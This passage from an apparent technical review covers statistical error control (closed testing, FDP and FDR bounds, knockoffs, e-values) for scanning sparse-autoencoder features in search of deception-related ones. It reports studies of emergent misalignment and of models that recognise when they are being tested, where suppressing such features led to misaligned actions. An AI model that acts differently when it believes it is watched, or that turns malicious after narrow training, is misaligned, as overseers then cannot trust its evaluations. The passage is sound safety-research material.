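Suppose a procedure with FDP control at (0.1, 0.05) returns 100 flags. With 95% confidence, at most 10 are spurious. If an analyst keeps only 12 of the flags, as many as 10 of those could be spurious, so the original guarantee implies only that their FDP is at most 83%.

Suppose 10 of 100 flags are spurious. An analyst who kept 12 at random would expect about one spurious flag among them, but people don't choose at random. Many of the dull features are correct flags, such as a feature for "however" that fires more in deceptive answers only because they are longer. Removing 60 such features is sensible, but it leaves 10 spurious flags among the remaining 40, which raises the FDP from 10% to 25%.

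FWER control still holds after this kind of trimming, because removing flags cannot add a spurious one. The k-FWER limit on the number of spurious flags also holds, though they may make up a larger share of the shorter list. FDR control can fail, because the team could keep a single spurious flag whenever the list had one, which would make the FDP 1. The average FDP would then equal the probability of any spurious flag, so keeping that average at or below 0.1 whichever flags the team kept would require a FWER of at most 0.1.

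Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, propose reversing the usual roles. Instead of choosing an error rate and accepting whatever list the procedure returns, the researcher chooses the list, and the procedure returns a limit on its spurious flags. For this to work, the limits must hold for every possible list at once. If T is the unknown set of true nulls and t(S) is the limit for a set S, the requirement is

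P(|S ∩ T| ≤ t(S) for every set S) ≥ 1 − α.

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of true nulls in S. The team can look at the p-values, read the descriptions and change its mind as often as it likes, because the limit already covers whatever set it ends up with. Closed testing provides useful limits for all the possible sets, even though 32,768 features give about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ of them.

### Closed testing on four features

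Closed testing dates from 1976, and statisticians long used it only to control the FWER. For every combination of features, it runs a level-α test, called a local test, of the null hypothesis that none of those features are related to the concept. A common choice is Simes' test, which rejects a combination of n features if, for some i, its i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/n. The test is valid if the true nulls satisfy Simes' inequality.

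*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) describes a case with four hypotheses. With α = 0.05, p-values of 0.026, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.20 for features 1 to 4 would fit this case. The four hypotheses give 15 combinations to test.

| Combination | Simes' thresholds | Local test | Closed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
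| all four | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | rejects | rejects |
| any three | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | rejects | rejects |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 0.025, 0.05 | rejects | rejects |
| {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} | 0.025, 0.05 | does not reject | does not reject |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.05 | rejects | does not reject |
| {4} | 0.05 | does not reject | does not reject |

The last column follows from the closed testing rule, which rejects a combination only if the local tests reject it and every larger combination that contains it. For example, the local tests reject {1} but not {1,4}, so closed testing does not reject {1}. It rejects {1,2} because the local tests reject {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and all four together.

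The limit t(S) is the size of the largest combination within S that closed testing does not reject. For S = {1,2,3}, closed testing rejects every pair but no single feature, so t(S) = 1. With 95% confidence, at least two of the three features are real, but the team can't tell which. Holm's procedure flags nothing because the smallest p-value, 0.026, is above its first threshold of 0.0125.

The proof uses the set T of all true nulls, which is one of the combinations. The local test rejects T with probability at most α. If it does not reject T, closed testing can't reject any subset of T, including the set of true nulls in S. S therefore contains at most t(S) true nulls. This argument works for every S at once because it depends on a single event, the local test not rejecting T.

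Christopher Genovese and Larry Wasserman had found the same limits in 2006 without using closed testing. They treat every combination that the local tests do not reject as a candidate for T, and take the candidate that overlaps most with S. In the example, the candidates are {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} and {4}, and each shares at most one feature with {1,2,3}.

### From four features to 32,768

Testing every combination in a large dictionary is impossible, but for Simes' test Goeman, Meijer and their co-authors found an exact shortcut. The first step is to find h, the size of the largest combination that closed testing does not reject. For each size, it is enough to test the features with the largest p-values, since they are the hardest to reject. The number of real features in S is then at least

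1 − u + (the number of features in S with p ≤ uα/h),

for every u from 1 to the size of S, and the team uses whichever u gives the highest value. The reason is that if u true nulls had p-values at or below uα/h, closed testing would reject them, so at most u − 1 of the features counted can be spurious. In the four-feature example, h = 2, and u = 2 gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 real features among the first three.

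In the running example, suppose 100 features have p-values of 10⁻⁵ and the rest are unremarkable. Holm's procedure flags none of the 100. Simes' test does not reject the set containing all the unremarkable features and six of the 100, but it does reject if a seventh is added. Any selection from the 100 therefore contains at most six spurious features, so at least six of an analyst's 12 favourites are real. Under the same assumption, the undivided stepup procedure for the FDP flags all 100 but allows 10 to be spurious, so it guarantees only that at least two of the 12 are real.

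This assumes that Simes' inequality holds for the unrelated features, which is plausible for a dictionary but not certain. To allow for arbitrary dependence, the team can divide each local test's thresholds by the harmonic sum for its number of features. In the example, this raises the limit from 6 to 71 spurious features, so at least 29 of the 100 are still real, but the 12 favourites could all be spurious. With fresh prompts, the team could test only those 12, and Holm's first threshold would be 0.0042.

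The limits also apply to lists from Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Simes' inequality, with 95% confidence, the share of spurious flags is at most 20q for every target q simultaneously. Markov's inequality gives the same bound, but only for a q chosen in advance. With α = 1/2 (50% confidence), the bound falls from 20q to 2q, so a team that needs only a median-type guarantee can choose q afterwards without loosening the bound much. Adding features that Benjamini–Hochberg does not flag at q = α to a selection never raises the number of real features guaranteed in it.

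Closed testing can be far more useful for groups of features than for single features. Goeman and colleagues prove that as the number of independent tests grows and the sample size stays fixed, the share of real effects that closed testing can identify individually normally shrinks towards zero. But if the signal is strong enough, closed testing can still certify sets of features that meet any chosen limit on the FDP, and the size of these sets grows in proportion to the number of tests.

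### Every method is a form of closed testing

Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) prove in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* that a team loses nothing by considering only closed testing. Any method that limits the number or proportion of spurious flags with a fixed confidence, for one list or many, is either equivalent to a closed testing procedure or uniformly improved by one, meaning that the new limits are never worse and are sometimes better. They also prove that a closed testing procedure defined for dictionaries of every size can't be uniformly improved if and only if none of its local tests can be.

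The proof first extends a method's guarantee to all sets, a step called interpolation. If at most 10 of 100 flags are spurious, any selection that includes 12 of those flags contains at least two real features, whatever else the team adds. After interpolation, the method implies a local test for each combination, which rejects whenever the method guarantees at least one real feature in it. If every null in the combination is true, any such guarantee is an error, so the test rejects with probability at most α. Closed testing with these local tests then recovers all the method's limits.

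Applied to a combination of n features, Bonferroni's correction rejects if the smallest p-value is at most α/n. Closed testing with these local tests gives Holm's procedure, which improves on Bonferroni's correction.

Closed testing with Simes' test is also at least as good as the undivided FDP procedures. If the stepup version flags R features, the same steps as in Guo and colleagues' short proof for the FDP show that Simes' test rejects every combination that includes more than ⌊γR⌋ of them. Closed testing therefore limits the number of spurious flags on the list to at most ⌊γR⌋, a bound at least as tight as the stepup procedure's. This holds for every γ at once, so the team can choose γ after seeing the results. A team that accepts Simes' inequality has no statistical reason to use the undivided stepwise procedures.

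For the procedures that allow arbitrary dependence, the theorem guarantees that an equal or better closed testing procedure exists, but it doesn't provide a fast way to compute one. It also doesn't identify the best local test for a given scan. The team has to choose the local test, α and the hypotheses before it sees the data. If it redefines deception or invents a new combination of activations to test after reading the results, the limits no longer apply.

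### Limits along a ranked list

Often a team only wants to decide how far down the ranking to go. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, give a simple formula for this. With probability at least 1 − α, the number of spurious features among the k smallest p-values is at most

⌊c(1 + s·p(k))⌋, where c = log(1/α) / log(1 + log(1/α)),

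for every k at once. At α = 0.05, c is about 2.163. The product s·p(k) is the number of p-values at or below p(k) that chance would produce if every null were true. The limit is thus a little more than twice that number, plus two.

Suppose a scan of 32,768 features gives 20 p-values of 10⁻⁶, 80 of 10⁻⁵, 100 of 10⁻⁴ and 100 of 10⁻³, and the rest are larger. The table compares the formula with closed testing based on Simes' test, both at α = 0.05.

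| Features kept | Largest p-value | Expected by chance | Katsevich and Ramdas: most that can be spurious | Simes closed testing: most that can be spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 2 (2%) | 6 (6%) |
| 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 9 (5%) | 65 (33%) |
| 300 | 10⁻³ | 33 | 73 (24%) | 165 (55%) |

Simes' test is better at the top of the list, and the formula is much better further down. At α = 0.05 the formula always allows at least two spurious features, so it can never certify any individual feature. But if an analyst picks 12 of the first 100 features, it certifies that at least 10 of them are real.

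However, the formula requires the true-null p-values to be independent of one another, though they may depend in any way on the p-values of the real features. The proof also requires α to be at most 0.31. Learned features violate the independence assumption. In the earlier dictionary of 819 blocks of 40 near-copies, a single block with a p-value below about 0.0005 puts 40 spurious features on the list, which is more than the formula's limit. This happens in about 35% of scans instead of 5%. The limits from Simes' test still hold in that dictionary because the blocks are independent of one another.

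Katsevich and Ramdas also cover hypotheses that arrive one at a time, and rankings fixed in advance, such as one from an earlier scan. Another version is for knockoffs, the synthetic control copies mentioned earlier. Each variable gets a score that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the variable is irrelevant, and the signs of irrelevant variables' scores are independent by construction. The formula then replaces s·p(k) with the number of negative scores so far, and c rises to about 4.5.

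They used this version on genetic data from the UK Biobank to measure how much shorter the list of discoveries gets when researchers can choose it after seeing the results. For platelet count, the original analysis had found 1,460 genetic regions at an FDR of 0.1. Requiring 95% confidence that at most 10% were spurious reduced the list to 813, and with the same confidence researchers could also choose a list of 270 with at most 1.5% spurious. The list shrank proportionally more for traits with fewer discoveries, from 514 to 100 for cardiovascular disease and from 50 to none for diabetes.

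Goeman and colleagues used the ranked-list formula to check their theorem in a simulation of 1,000 independent tests, 200 of them with real effects. They looked at the 200 smallest p-values. For effects of medium strength, the original formula guaranteed an average of 40.6 real effects among them. Interpolation raised this to 71.8, closed testing to 76.4, and sharper local tests to 81.2. All four versions have the same confidence level and assumptions.

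### The e-closure principle

Closed testing does not cover the FDR, which is an average. Two groups filled this gap in 2025, and their joint paper, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, calls the result the e-closure principle. It replaces the local test of each combination N with an e-value e_N, whose average is at most 1 if N is the set of true nulls. A team may report a list R at level α if

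|R ∩ N| / |R| ≤ α·e_N for every combination N.

The left-hand side is what the FDP would be if N were the set of true nulls. One of the combinations is the actual set of true nulls, so the FDP of R is at most α times an e-value, and the average FDP is at most α. The same e-value limits the FDP of every permitted list, so the team can choose among these lists after seeing the data. Conversely, every procedure that controls the FDR is a special case of this rule.

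In the earlier example of three features with e-values of 60, 39 and 11, let e_N be the average e-value of the features in N, which is valid under any dependence. At α = 0.05, the team may report all three features, any two of them, or either of the first two alone. It may not report the third alone, because that would require an e-value of 20, compared with only 10 when it is reported in a pair.

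This freedom does not turn FDR control into FDP control, because the 5% still limits the average FDP over repeated scans. But the principle includes FDP control as a special case. In that case, e_N is 1/α when a local test rejects N and 0 otherwise, and the error being averaged is 1 when the FDP exceeds γ and 0 otherwise. The permitted lists are then exactly those for which closed testing limits the FDP to γ.

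A team can also choose which error rate to use after seeing the results. In the three-feature example, it may report feature 1 alone or feature 2 alone. Xu and colleagues prove that the set of all features that could each be reported alone has an FWER of at most α, so the team could report features 1 and 2 together with FWER control. If the e-values do not depend on α, the team may also choose α after seeing the data, but the guarantee is then that the average of FDP/α is at most 1.

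How much choice the team gets depends on the e-values. With the e-values that most directly reproduce Benjamini–Hochberg, the team can choose only the original list, unless the procedure flags every feature. The principle has still led to more powerful procedures, including Goeman's improvement of Benjamini–Hochberg, described earlier. For arbitrary dependence, Xu and colleagues improved the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, raising the number of discoveries among 7,128 genes from 743 to 799 at a target of 0.1.

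### The cost of computing the limits

For a dictionary of 32,768 features, the shortcut for Simes' test takes on the order of half a million steps to find h. Computing the limit for each selection then takes a number of steps proportional to the selection's size, so an analyst can try hundreds of selections and see each limit almost immediately. The R package hommel implements the method.

For other local tests that compare sorted p-values with fixed thresholds, Goeman, Hemerik and Solari give an exact shortcut whose running time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. It took less than 0.1 seconds for 1,000 hypotheses, which suggests it would take under two minutes for the dictionary.

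E-closure takes more computation. Checking one list with averaged e-values takes roughly as many steps as finding h. Finding the largest permitted list may take about 1.6×10¹⁰ steps, though often far fewer. That is at least 2,000 times faster than the worst case of the cubic-time algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2025. The number of steps in the improved Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure still grows with the cube of the number of features, so it is hard to use on a full dictionary.

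A team that has sorted its features into clusters can use a different shortcut. It first computes an upper limit on the number of true nulls in each cluster, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold at once. It then combines these to limit the number of true nulls in any selection. If one cluster has at most five true nulls, and the analyst picks 12 features from it and three from elsewhere, at most eight of the 15 are true nulls. Finding the best limit is generally too slow when clusters overlap arbitrarily, but it is practical if any two clusters are either separate or one inside the other, as when each layer of a model contains groups of similar features.

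*Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (Durand, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes the limits for an entire ranked list under this condition. It adds one feature at a time and updates the previous limit instead of starting again. With 1,000 clusters and 32,768 features, it takes on the order of 3×10⁷ steps instead of 10¹². In one of Durand's experiments, this algorithm and a method for removing redundant clusters together cut the computing time by a factor of 33,000.

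## What happened when researchers controlled false discoveries among model features?

The best-documented safety scans have not used any of these procedures. AI laboratories have picked features by rank and then tested those features in other ways. A few researchers have controlled an error rate on learned features, but they studied film reviews, sentence completion and survey answers rather than deception.

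### Scans at OpenAI and Anthropic

A model trained on bad data from a narrow area, such as insecure code, can become malicious on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched OpenAI's GPT-4o for the features behind it. They started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features and 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and narrowed down the features in three rounds.

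1. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after the bad training, averaged over nine misaligned versions of the model, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They raised the strength for each of the 40 as far as they could while keeping incoherence at or below 10%, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

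The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

The method's description gives no error rate for any of these cuts. The first cut returns 1,000 features regardless of the data. A p-value would not have helped much there, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and probably shifts almost every active feature a little. The steering round would have been easier to test. Suppose the unsteered model answers all 44 prompts acceptably, and steering with one feature makes 15 of the answers bad. An exact paired test gives a one-sided p-value of 2⁻¹⁵, or 3.1×10⁻⁵, which is below Holm's first threshold for 1,000 tests, 5×10⁻⁵. With 14 bad answers, the p-value would be slightly above the threshold. So 44 prompts were enough to detect features with strong effects while controlling the FWER.

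The ten features are unlikely to be chance findings, because steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models and the features worked across several of those models. But Wang and colleagues measured the effects on the same prompts they used to choose the features, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large.

A later study with the same approach, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), took the 200 features with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease for each type of training data. It then chose among them by hand, prioritizing features with descriptions such as manipulative or deceptive language. Choosing by hand would have removed the FDP guarantee even if the original list had one.

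Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) compares an early snapshot of the model with the final one and lists, for each of six sets of prompts, the ten features whose activation rose most. The card doesn't state how many features were compared, but one is numbered 1,016,802, so there were probably more than a million. The researchers suspected that the model was increasingly recognising when it was being tested. They picked four features from the comparison that seemed related to this, found six more by ad hoc methods, and added four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts.

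They then suppressed each of the 14 directions on 100 scenarios meant to elicit misaligned actions. The unmodified model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing some of the directions led to misaligned actions in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features had no such effect.

The random features are a useful control because they show that steering strongly in an arbitrary direction does not usually cause misbehaviour. But ten are too few to test a single direction, since the smallest possible p-value from ranking it against them is 1/11. Comparing the steered model with the unmodified one gives stronger evidence. If steering causes misbehaviour in eight scenarios and stops it in none, the one-sided p-value is 2⁻⁸, or 0.0039, just above Holm's first threshold of 0.0036 for 14 tests. With nine such scenarios, the p-value is 0.0020, which is below the threshold. However,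 the researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects visible, and correcting for 14 tests does not account for that choice.

Anthropic reports that the comparison found no features related to deception or secrecy, and adds that the experiments are "far from airtight". The published lists could not rule out such features, because a deception feature ranked eleventh would not appear on them.

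The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to giving an error rate. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such signs, either in its activations or in its own words. In ordinary internal use, only 7 of about 2,700 turns did. If those seven were all false alarms, and false alarms were equally common in the audits, about 3% of the flagged audit turns would be spurious. Anthropic warns that the false-alarm rate could be higher in high-stakes conversations. The estimate also measures false alarms among turns, not among features in a list.

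### Knockoffs as control copies

Enkhbayar was the first to apply Model-X knockoffs to sparse-autoencoder features. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the label. The method has four steps.

1. Without using the labels, generate a knockoff for every feature, so that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged.
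2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and the knockoffs together.
3. Give each feature a score W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Flag every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, it is no more useful to the model than its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates the number of spurious flags at or above t. Knockoff+, the version with the extra 1 in the numerator, controls the FDR at q for any sample size. Because of the extra 1, it flags either no features or at least 10 at q = 0.1, and either none or at least 20 at q = 0.05.

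The method needs no p-values, and the features can be correlated in any way. The difficulty lies in the first step, which requires the joint distribution of the features. For jointly normal features with covariance matrix Σ, there is a simple recipe. After centring the features X, compute

X̃ = X(I − sΣ⁻¹) + noise,

where the noise is normal with covariance 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹. The knockoffs X̃ then have the same covariance matrix as the originals, and the covariance between a feature and its own knockoff is the feature's variance minus s. A larger s makes the two easier to tell apart, which gives the test more power. But s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and that eigenvalue is close to zero if any two features are near-copies.

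### 129 features for film reviews

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The dictionary for that layer has 32,768 features, and the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation. A penalised logistic regression on these features and their knockoffs gave a threshold of 0.158 at q = 0.1, and 129 features passed it. Eleven features must have scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and one more would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

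The pre-filter does not use the labels, so it does not bias the scores. It was needed because estimating Σ reliably requires more sentences than features. But it excluded 98.4% of the dictionary before any test, and it favoured features that fire often. Eight of the ten highest-scoring features were active on more than a quarter of the sentences. A deception feature that fires on one prompt in a thousand would probably not pass such a filter.

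Drawing the knockoffs from a normal distribution is a more serious weakness. The third-ranked feature, for example, was exactly zero on all but 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff adds continuous noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Swapping the feature with its knockoff therefore changes the joint distribution. The score of an irrelevant feature may then be more likely to have one sign than the other, and the proof of FDR control no longer applies. The abstract acknowledges the "Gaussian surrogate", but the introduction says the method does not assume normality.

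Nearly identical features could also make it hard for the regression to distinguish features from their knockoffs. Enkhbayar added 0.002 to the diagonal of Σ to keep the calculation stable, and used the same s for every feature. If two of the 512 features were almost identical, s would fall to about 0.004, and a feature with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.996 with its knockoff.

Nobody knows which of the 512 features matter for sentiment, so the study can't show how many of the 129 selected features are spurious. Its supporting figures don't show this either. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the others, but selecting features for their high scores guarantees a ratio well above 1. Taking the top quarter of values from a single normal distribution centred on zero gives a ratio of about 2. The 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same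 sentences that trained the classifier. Made-up labels that depend on a known subset of the real activations would have been a better check, because the true share of spurious selections would then be known.

Enkhbayar also reads too much into the features that failed. The paper concludes that about 75% of the 512 features represent noise or spurious correlations, but missing a threshold does not show that a feature is irrelevant. The signs of the scores suggest a somewhat lower share. Only 180 scores were zero or negative. If the knockoffs are valid, irrelevant features should have at least as many zero or negative scores as positive ones, so roughly 360 features at most, or 70%, would be irrelevant. The paper treats the most negative scores as evidence of "actively misleading" features, although irrelevant features are expected to produce negative scores by chance.

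Even perfect knockoffs would not support the paper's claim that at most 10% of the 129 are false, because FDR control doesn't bound the FDP of one list. The list also comes from a single random draw of knockoffs, and another draw would probably give a somewhat different list.

### Testing whether the model needs a feature

In the 2026 workshop poster *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests features for causal necessity instead of association. The null hypothesis is that the model does not need the feature for the task. The data come from paired ablations, which compare the model's output on a prompt with and without the feature.

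The earlier betting scheme for paired prompts can be adapted to such data. The adapted scheme multiplies the capital by 1 + D/2 after each independently drawn prompt, where D is the drop in the model's score when the feature is removed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If removing the feature doesn't lower the score on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the capital gives a valid e-value whenever the team stops. Khera builds an e-process for each feature from the paired ablations and applies e-BH to control the FDR.

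On a synthetic task with known answers, the e-BH procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 0.05. Ten runs are too few to check that target closely. A procedure that returned an entirely false list in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of making no false discoveries in ten runs. The guarantee for e-BH rests on a proof, so the simulation mainly shows that the implementation has no gross error.

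The other trial used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task as Moghadasi and Ghaderi. The procedure flagged 6 of 89 candidates, and five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task. Each flagged feature needed an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, which is strong evidence for a single feature. But if the procedure always returned six flags, an FDR of 0.05 would still allow one of them to be spurious in 30% of scans. The FDR guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, and it holds only if nobody chose them by looking at the same ablation results.

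Khera reports that Gaussian knockoffs found nothing on the same data. This is limited evidence about the relative power of the two methods, because at a target of 0.05, knockoff+ must return either no features or at least 20, so it could never have returned the same six. The two methods also test different hypotheses.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi show that a feature can be strongly associated with a model's failures without being necessary for them. The feature they flagged most strongly under Holm's procedure fires on "the keys". When they removed it from all 45 prompts with that phrase, the number of correct answers fell from three to two, so the feature was not what made the model fail. They also repeated the scan on prompts generated with five random seeds. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts each time, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five scans. FWER control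 had limited the chance of a spurious flag in the original scan, but it did not guarantee which feature would rank first.

A third check compared the features with the model's raw activations. A classifier using the 768 raw activation values predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, and one using the top 100 features reached 0.927. The features had an unfair advantage because Moghadasi and Ghaderi had chosen them using all 300 prompts, including those later used as test data.

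Other ablation studies control errors across layers or for a single causal claim, rather than across individual features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the effects of ablating single-token features with those of random controls in each layer. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the difference was significant in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for one family of dictionaries and in 24 of 25 for another. Each test covered at least 51 features together, so a significant result for a layer does not identify any particular feature that the model needs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that stay valid when the researcher checks the results continuously, even if the researcher also shifts the sampling towards suspected failures. Each interval applies to the average effect in one causal claim, so a list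 of features would need a further correction.

### Thousands of features in survey answers

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, controlled the k-FWER on a much larger set of features. The study was social science and used the language model only to read text. Carlson ran each survey answer through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features in one layer's dictionary fired on at least one token.

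The first dataset contained 1,033 answers from an experiment. Participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and explained why they thought the person had joined. They were randomly assigned one of two versions of the tweet, in which the person had joined either before or after reading an article supporting the campaign. For each of 12,005 features, the null hypothesis was that the version made no difference to how often the feature appeared in the answers.

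Carlson used the simple one-step version of Romano and Wolf's bootstrap. At α = 0.05, it flagged two features with k = 1 and 11 with k = 5. So at least seven of the 11 are real, with 95% confidence. The 11 features probably represent fewer than 11 concepts, because seven of their descriptions mention articles.

The published test statistics allow a comparison with the procedures that are valid under any dependence. If the p-values come from the normal distribution, Holm's procedure also flags two features, but Lehmann and Romano's procedure with k = 5 flags only three. Their cut-off allows for the worst-case dependence, so an average of only 0.25 unrelated features would pass it. If the features were independent, the cut-off could be loose enough for an average of 1.97 to pass, and five or more would still pass in only 5% of scans. The bootstrap flagged eight more features because it accounts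 for the real dependence, which was far from the worst case.

In exchange, the bootstrap guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Carlson extends it to cases where the features far outnumber the answers, provided that

k⁸ · log⁵(pn) / n

approaches zero, where p is the number of features and n the number of answers. In this experiment, the expression is about 1,100 for k = 1 and over 400 million for k = 5. That does not show that the procedure failed, because the condition describes a limit and leaves out unknown constants. But it gives no assurance for 1,033 answers either. Since chance decided who saw which tweet, shuffling the two versions among participants would have been a natural alternative with an exact guarantee, if the version had no joint effect on the unrelated features.

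The second dataset had 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by...". After removing features that fire often in general text, Carlson tested 3,915 features and flagged 818 with k = 5. The null hypothesis was that a feature has zero probability of appearing in an answer. A single appearance disproves that, and the analysis had already dropped features that never appeared, so there could be no false discoveries to control among the 818 flags. The confidence intervals from the same procedure are more informative. For example, a feature for monetary policy appears in an estimated 22% to 36% of the population's answers. With 95% confidence, fewer than five of the intervals miss the true value.

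### Four nulls, four meanings of "spurious"

The table compares the four trials that tested individual features, using the experiment with the two tweets for the last row.

| Study | Features tested | A flag is spurious if the feature… | Error rate controlled | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 24,576 | has the same average activation on failures and successes | FWER at 0.05 | 146 |
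| Enkhbayar | 512 | adds nothing about sentiment to the other 511 | FDR at 0.1 | 129 |
| Khera | 89 | is not needed for the task | FDR at 0.05 | 6 |
| Carlson | 12,005 | appears equally often in both groups | k-FWER at 0.05, k = 5 | 11 |

Flagging the same feature can be correct in one row and spurious in another. Suppose a dictionary has two near-copies of a deception feature. Both are more active on deceptive prompts, so a test that compares average activations can correctly flag both. Knockoffs may flag neither, because each copy adds almost no information beyond the other. An ablation test may also miss both, because the model can still use one copy when the other is removed. A team could monitor for deception with either copy, but would have to ablate both together to remove the behaviour.

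None of these guarantees covers how a model will respond to steering. Guo and colleagues point out that neither knockoffs nor ablation-only tests measure the first-order effect of other interventions. They built their own discovery lists by applying Benjamini–Hochberg selection within each task, which flagged 756 feature–task pairs across four models. They found that discovery scores matched steering effects poorly even in these FDR-controlled lists.

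### Nobody seems to have controlled the FDP

No published study appears to have controlled the probability that the FDP exceeds a limit when scanning model features, whether with p-values, e-values or knockoffs. Carlson explains that the bootstrap theory can't yet provide this control, because the factor k⁸ means k can hardly grow with the list. The stepdown and stepup procedures with corrected thresholds don't have this problem, but none of these studies used them.

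Katsevich and Ramdas's formula bounds the number of spurious flags from knockoffs using only the number of negative scores. Enkhbayar cites the journal version of their paper, but describes it as an extension of knockoffs to survival analysis and does not use the bound. Eleven scores are at or below −0.158, so with 95% confidence at most 53 flags are spurious (12 × 4.49, rounded down). That is 41% of the 129 features, about four times the share claimed in Enkhbayar's paper. The bound still assumes that the scores of irrelevant features are independently positive or negative with equal probability, which Gaussian knockoffs of sparse features do not guarantee.

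## How many dangerous features does strict control miss?

Every guarantee so far limits mistaken flags, and a team can satisfy all of them by flagging nothing. For a safety team, missing a real deception feature may be worse than a mistaken flag, because it can make a model look safer than it is. The risk of missing a feature depends on the size of its effect, the number of prompts and the threshold.

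### How many prompts a weak feature needs

If a feature fires with constant strength on about 4% of deceptive prompts and never on honest ones, its average activation is 0.3 standard deviations higher on deceptive prompts.

With n independent prompts in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about √(2/n) standard deviations. The feature's z-score is therefore roughly normal, with a mean of 0.3√(n/2) and a standard deviation of 1. The team flags the feature if its z-score exceeds z_u, the cut-off for a one-sided p-value of u. The probability of this is the power of the test. For 80% power, the mean has to be 0.84 above the cut-off, so

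n = 2(z_u + 0.84)² / 0.3².

| Threshold | p-value | z_u | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 1.64 | 137 |
| k-FWER, k = 50 | 7.6×10⁻⁵ | 3.79 | 476 |
| Holm or undivided FDP stepdown, first flag | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 4.67 | 674 |
| FDP stepdown divided by D, first flag | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | 5.03 | 765 |
| FDP stepdown divided by C, first flag | 1.8×10⁻⁷ | 5.09 | 783 |

Correcting for 32,768 tests, however they depend on each other, multiplies the number of prompts needed by less than six. The effect size matters more, since halving it quadruples every figure in the last column. A two-sided test needs 27% more prompts than a one-sided test without a correction, but 5% more at Holm's first threshold.

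Strict control misses the most dangerous features when a team collects only enough prompts for one test and then runs thousands. With 137 prompts per group, this feature has a 10% chance of passing the k-FWER threshold and a 1.4% chance of passing Holm's.

The normal approximation is rough for features that rarely fire. For the feature that fires on 4% of deceptive prompts, an exact permutation test reaches 80% power at Holm's first threshold with about 550 prompts per group, which is fewer than the formula gives.

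### Putting a limit on the misses

Bartroff defines a counterpart of the FDP for unflagged features, called the false nondiscovery proportion (FNP). It is the proportion of real features among those the team accepts as unrelated, or 0 if the team accepts none. The sequential procedures can keep the probability that the FNP exceeds a limit γ₂ at or below β while also controlling the FDP, whatever the dependence between features.

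They do this with the lower boundaries, which are set so that a real feature has at most a β_w chance of falling to the w-th lower boundary before it reaches the highest upper one. The values β_w come from the same formulas as the critical values for the FDP, with γ₂ and β in place of γ and α.

The team has to choose the smallest effect that counts as real. A feature with a tiny effect behaves almost exactly like an unrelated one, so no finite number of prompts can limit the misses among all real features. In Bartroff's simulations, the real effects were half a standard deviation, and the guarantee would not have covered a stream with half that effect. With 500 streams and 400 real effects, the FNP exceeded 0.1 in only 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, although the guarantee allowed 20%.

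A more basic problem is that the FNP can be low in a feature scan even when the scan misses most of the related features, because unrelated features make up most of the denominator. Suppose 300 of the 32,768 features are related to deception, each with an effect of 0.3, and the team has 137 prompts per group. Holm's procedure finds about four of the 300 and misses about 296, so the FNP is about 296/32,764, or 0.9%. A team that flagged nothing would also meet a 10% limit on the FNP.

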